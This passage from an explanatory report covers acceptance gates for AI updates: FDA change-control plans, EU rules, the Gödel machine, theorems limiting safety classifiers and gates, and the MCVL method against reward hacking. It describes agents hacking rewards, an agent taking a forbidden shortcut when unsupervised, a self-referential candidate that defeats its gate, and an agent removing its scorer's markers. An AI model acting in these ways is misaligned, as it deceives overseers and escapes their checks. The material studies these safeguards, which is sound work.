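With half as many emergencies and the same proportions, the measured loss would still be 1 point, but the interval would extend to a loss of 3.3 points. The update would fail because the test was too small to rule out an unacceptable loss. As in PACE's betting test, a change is rejected unless there is enough evidence to support it.

The manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a computer fault that corrupted some of the recordings. If the failure stands, the manufacturer must record it and leave the update out of the device. Hospitals then keep using the previous version.

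This exception needs careful records, because a company could look for excuses only after bad results. As in any improvement loop, repeated attempts with new models also make a lucky pass more likely. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will avoid overfitting to it, but does not prescribe a method.

Suppose instead that the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but can also predict instability before it begins. Early warning could be more useful to doctors than fewer false alarms. The manufacturer would still need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

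### An update to a real device

The developers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the scarring lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, have updated it under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the process. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and the developers evaluated the model on a locked test set.

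The protocol also required a check that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. This check is important because the protocol reused the original targets. If the previous version had comfortably exceeded them, a new one could be noticeably worse and still meet them overall. A model could also improve on average while becoming less accurate for a small group.

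### Use of the plans and public information

The Congressional Research Service gives a total of about 1,450 authorised AI devices in June 2026, and *AEGIS* puts it above 1,500. Both totals include devices without plans, so they are only an upper limit on the number of devices with plans.

The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each update must reach and how users will learn about the update. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on principles for using such plans, likewise calls for enough detail to explain a device's safety and effectiveness. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. A hospital could then check whether a new version met the published criteria. But these are recommendations, and manufacturers may leave out trade secrets, so the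 published criteria may be less exact than those in the plan.

Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a device will keep working well. A locked model's accuracy can fall without any change to its code if, for example, a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor for this and asks whether they can return devices to an earlier version. The FDA's public database is a poor backup because companies don't have to report gradual decline, according to *AEGIS*. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

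### The European rule

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A "substantial modification" normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes do not need a new assessment if the provider defined them during the first one and included them in the technical documentation.

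The EU's Act is much less detailed than the American rules. It does not specify how precisely a provider must define future changes, so it is unclear whether "periodic retraining on new hospital data" would be enough or whether the provider must also name the data sources, tests and pass marks. A vague description would leave the provider more freedom but give assessors less reason to trust an update they had not seen.

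Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's concept of "substantial modification", so a change that is exempt under one law could still need review under the other.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Manufacturers with an American plan could use it as a starting point for their European documentation, although European assessors may want different evidence.

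## Proofs about what an acceptance gate can guarantee

A medical update can pass every test in its plan and still be worse than the version it replaces, because results from a sample of patients depend partly on chance. A gate that required a proof instead of a test would not have this weakness. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (*Gödel Machines*, 2003) has such a gate. In 2026, other researchers proved limits on what gates, including much simpler ones, can guarantee.

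### The Gödel machine and its axioms

The Gödel machine starts with two programs, one that interacts with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. They describe the machine's hardware, initial software, environment and utility function (the formula for what it should maximise, usually expected future reward). The machine searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more utility than keeping its present software. Once it finds one, it runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

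A system that keeps its present software also keeps searching for better rewrites. A proof that switching is better therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls the result globally optimal, given the axioms.

Even the Gödel machine has protected components. No rewrite can touch its clock or the memory that receives outside inputs, including rewards, so it can't directly write itself a high reward. At the start, a search program can build a proof only through six fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, none of which can insert an invalid step. EURISKO had no such protection against H59. The Gödel machine may later replace the six instructions, or even its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to its current utility function.

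The machine must still assume its axioms are true. If the leaf team's axioms stated that healthy leaves never have spots, the machine could validly prove that the best classifier labels every spotted leaf diseased. It may also revise its axioms, but only after justifying the change with a proof from the old ones, so a false axiom can remain indefinitely.

The proof requirement is also impractical. Nobody can write down axioms that would let the machine prove an edit to `train.py` will help on leaves in a field. Even with suitable axioms, the search could take far too long. The initial searcher tries out programs that write proofs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. If the right program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 possibilities, it gets 1 step in every 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, the searcher would need over 3,000 years for each step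 of that program. The machine could speed up its searcher, but it would first have to prove that the change helps.

Some useful rewrites can't be proved useful, because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limit. But people can adopt a change because it works well in tests, while a Gödel machine can do so only if its axioms let it turn the test results into a proof.

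### Keeping the total risk finite

A gate without proofs will make errors, and in a long run they add up. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that sorts proposed changes to a system's parameters into safe and unsafe. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$th proposal if it is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. The gate should satisfy two conditions:

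$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

Under the first condition, the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, however long the run. The second condition excludes gates that stay safe by eventually rejecting every change.

A constant error rate fails the first condition. If a gate wrongly accepts 1 per cent of unsafe changes and receives 500 independent unsafe proposals, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3 per cent. PACE's limit of 5 per cent per candidate has the same weakness. If the error rate for the $n$th proposal is $0.01/n^2$, the chance of any error in an endless run is at most $0.01\times\pi^2/6$, which is less than 1.7 per cent.

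By the 500th proposal, however, this stricter gate may accept only 1 unsafe change in 25 million, so it has to reject nearly everything that resembles one. Suppose the gate gives each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate then accepts a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+1)$ of safe changes, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

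| False-acceptance rate | Chance of accepting any of 500 unsafe changes | Average number accepted out of 500 safe changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every proposal | 99.3% | 46 |
| $0.01/n^2$ | under 1.7% | 0.2 |
| the same total risk, spread evenly | under 1.7% | 0.7 |

Either low-risk gate would probably finish the run without accepting a single change.

Scrivens proves that this conflict is general. For any classifier, at every step,

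$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta<1,$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much safe and unsafe changes differ. For the bell curves above, $\beta$ can be 2/3. If $\delta_n$ falls as $1/n^2$, then $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^{4/3}$ and its total is finite. The gate meets the first condition but fails the second.

The proof assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that the gate can't find any set of features that only safe changes have. It also assumes that no features favour safe changes too strongly, that the mix of proposals stays the same throughout the run, and that the false-acceptance rate falls at least as fast as some power $1/n^p$ with $p>1$. A rate such as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$ falls more slowly but still has a finite sum, and a classifier with that rate can in principle meet both conditions.

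A separate result covers those slower schedules. Over $N$ proposals with a total false-acceptance rate of $B$, a classifier can accept at most

$$U^*(N,B)=N\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\right)$$

safe changes on average, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the centres of the bell curves in standard deviations. With $\Delta=1$ and $B=1$, the limit is about 9 changes in 100 proposals and 87 in a million. A gate that made no errors and accepted half of the safe changes would accept 500,000 in the longer run.

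### A region where every change is safe

Scrivens also gives a way out, which relies on staying close to a system already known to be safe. The main example is a small neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. The gate works as follows:

1. Find a network that steers the robot safely along a fixed set of routes, and measure its closest approach to an obstacle, $m$.
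2. Find a number $L$ such that changing the parameters by a distance $x$ shifts the robot's path by at most $Lx$.
3. Accept any change smaller than $r=m/L$.

In one experiment, $m$ was 0.326 and $L$ was 44.6, so $r$ was about 0.0073. A change smaller than $r$ moves the path by less than 0.326, so the robot still clears every obstacle. If $L$ is correct, this gate never accepts an unsafe change on those routes. The gate takes almost no time to run because it only measures a distance.

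Scrivens presents this as an advantage of verification over classification, but the distance check is itself a yes-or-no rule about the parameters. The theorem does not apply to it because the overlap assumption fails close to the verified network, where every change is safe. For the same reason, the theorem would not apply to a classifier that used the same distance. The important step is finding a region that contains only safe changes, which requires knowledge about the system that training examples may not provide.

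The region can be very small. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) first tried random changes with a typical length of about 0.155, 21 times the radius, and the gate accepted none. When the changes were about 30 times smaller, it accepted all 500. A search within one such region improved the robot's performance by about 3 per cent before reaching the edge.

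To move beyond the current region, the system can run the full safety check on its new parameters and draw a new region around them. With ten regions in a row, a simulated robot arm gained 4.31 points of reward on average. In the obstacle task, the full check took about 410 milliseconds and the distance check took 0.01 milliseconds, so running the full check once per region is practical there.

The value of $L$ is harder to establish. In the obstacle experiment, Scrivens estimated it from trial changes and multiplied the largest estimate by 2.5. That leaves a margin but doesn't rule out a change with a larger effect. Provable values give much smaller regions. In a comparison of networks of several sizes, the provable radius for a network with 240 parameters was 0.0021, while the estimated radius was 0.026. For a network with 17,408 parameters, the provable radius was 0.00003 and the estimated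 radius was 0.024.

The published experiments on language models depend on estimates of $L$ and on what counts as safe. In a test on GPT-2, an early language model, "safe" meant only that the model had not become much worse at predicting ordinary text. In a test on a model with 7.6 billion parameters, a stricter set of 50 prompts caught 20 violations that a simpler check had missed. A correct distance check would preserve whatever the safety test measures, including the test's mistakes.

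Scrivens reports that all eighteen classifiers tried on the 240-parameter network failed to meet the two conditions. This is weaker support for the theorem than it sounds, because most were fixed classifiers with a roughly constant error rate, which fails the first condition by definition. A more interesting classifier was retrained during the run and rejected everything after step 42.

### A candidate that contradicts the gate

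Even a gate with perfect knowledge of its test would face another limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict, whatever program it is given, can both accept every improvement and reject every other change.

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. For any gate, there is a candidate that defeats it:

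1. The current program outputs 0, so it scores 0.
2. The candidate contains the gate's code and can obtain a copy of its own code, which a standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows is always possible.
3. The candidate runs the gate on itself to learn the verdict.
4. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, it accepts a program that is no better than the old one. If it rejects the candidate, it rejects an improvement. More computing power would not help, because the same construction works against a more powerful gate.

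Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can answer a question like this one correctly for every other program. Their construction also covers an easier task, in which the gate only has to pick an improvement from any list that contains one. Every program on the list is a copy of the current one except the first, which outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it does not. The first program is therefore useless if the gate picks it, and otherwise it is the only improvement on the list and the gate has missed it.

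Adding randomness to the gate or hiding its code doesn't restore the two guarantees. A gate that uses random coin flips and errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible flips and return the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. The proof doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program with a fixed verdict.

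A gate that rejects everything is guaranteed never to accept a bad change, just as one that accepts everything is guaranteed never to reject a good one. The Gödel machine's gate is a more useful compromise. It accepts only improvements if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many other improvements.

Both guarantees hold again if the gate sets limits in advance on how long each candidate may run, how many proposals it considers and how long each proposal may take to produce. The gate can then run every candidate and compare the scores. The self-contradicting candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, and the gate takes longer than that.

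These guarantees apply only to what a candidate does within the time limit. Suppose a program can solve all ten tasks but exceeds the limit on each, so it scores 0. Each update then makes it solve one task within the limit and fail another completely. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. Every acceptance was correct by the timed score. If the team cares about slow correct answers, it has to repeat the test occasionally with a longer limit. Autoresearch's five-minute training runs carry a similar risk.

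### Judging changes by current values

The Gödel machine may change its utility function only if the present one favours the change. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned this idea into a practical gate without proofs. Their method, MCVL, treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent, because learning from it could change what the agent pursues. The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward to come. For each experience, it does the following:

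1. It compares the reward it received with the reward model's prediction. If they nearly match, it stores the experience for training.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of itself. One trains on past experiences plus the new one, and the other trains for the same number of steps without it.
3. It tries out both copies and scores them with its present reward model and value function.
4. It keeps the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

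The score for one trial of $n$ steps is

$$\hat G_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

where $R$ is the reward model, $Q$ is the value function, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

In one of the four test gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid of squares, the agent's task is to move a box upwards. A cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5, and an agent that keeps collecting it moves the box down. An ordinary agent learns to do this. With MCVL, the copy that learns from the false reward also seeks out the cell, but the current reward model comes from a version of the game without the cell and gives that behaviour a low score. The agent therefore discards the experience.

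How well the gate works depends on the timing of the comparison. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single training step, the gate did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, the values used to judge it had changed too.

The experiments also included three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A robot arm, for example, could earn a false bonus of 50 by holding its tip in one small region for 15 steps. Across all seven tasks, with ten runs each, MCVL did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary agents hacked their rewards. Training the robots with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

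A simpler method did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after its initial training, removed the gate and let the agent learn from everything. This matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. One of the other two was Tomato Watering, a gridworld where the agent can make every tomato look watered. MCVL worked there only because the researchers gave its gate a model of the tomatoes' real state. The version without a gate had no such model, so that comparison isn't fair. The frozen reward model also failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the agent should avoid a forbidden shortcut even if nobody is watching. The clearest evidence for the gate therefore comes from that single task.

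MCVL's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its scores. If each copy's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true performance, accepting an experience lowers true performance by at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with leaving it out. Most of the gridworlds used $\gamma = 0.95$ and 30-step trials. If the reward model were off by up to 0.05 at each step, those errors alone could add up to nearly 0.8, and the guarantee would allow a loss of about 1.6, while a single reward is at most 1. The error may be largest for reward hacks, because the reward model's training data contained none.

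The agent therefore needs good values to start with. Without initial training on experiences free of hacking, MCVL hacked the box game just as the ordinary agent did. If the reward model already rewards the wrong thing, such as collecting speed boosts instead of finishing a boat race, the gate will allow more of it. A change in appearance can also make detection less reliable, as happened in Absent Supervisor when the environment showed ten supervisors instead of one, although the task was the same.

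The reward model also keeps learning from accepted experiences, so the standard can change over time. Each comparison uses the agent's current values, so many small changes could add up to a large one. An MCVL agent could keep a copy of its first reward model as a second check, much as the FDA wants each update compared with the original device.

### Short runs and finite tests

Practical loops meet some of the conditions that restore guarantees. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch run finite programs under time limits, so a gate can at least measure a bounded score reliably if something outside the candidate enforces the limit. The known failures of practical loops have simpler causes than a program that runs its own gate. Agent 114 removed the markers that its scorer looked for, and the compliance agent lost its tax rules because of a wrong label. A team that tests one kind of program on a fixed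 set of tasks doesn't need the universal gate that the theorem of Moser and colleagues rules out.

The statistical limits apply more directly, because most practical gates make occasional errors. How strict they are depends on the length of the run and the quality of the evidence. Scrivens says a classifier may be good enough for about 100 proposals or fewer if the team can accept substantial risk. Over 500 proposals with a total false-acceptance rate of 1, the limit is about 15 safe changes if the bell curves are one standard deviation apart and 95 if they are two standard deviations apart.

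A team can often move the curves apart by testing more. If each test item provides independent evidence, four times as many items double the distance between them. Suppose a gate accepts half of all safe changes and at first 1 per cent of unsafe ones. To lower the rate for unsafe changes to $0.01/n^2$ for the $n$th proposal while still accepting half of the safe ones, the team would need about 5.3 times as many items for the 500th proposal as for the first. Such a gate could meet both conditions indefinitely. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the evidence does not keep improving. But the team would have to keep finding fresh items that measure the right thing.

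The first condition is also stricter than some loops need, because it counts any accepted unsafe change as a failure, even a reversible one. A constant error rate may be acceptable for edits to `train.py`, which the team can undo, but not for permission to open a network connection.
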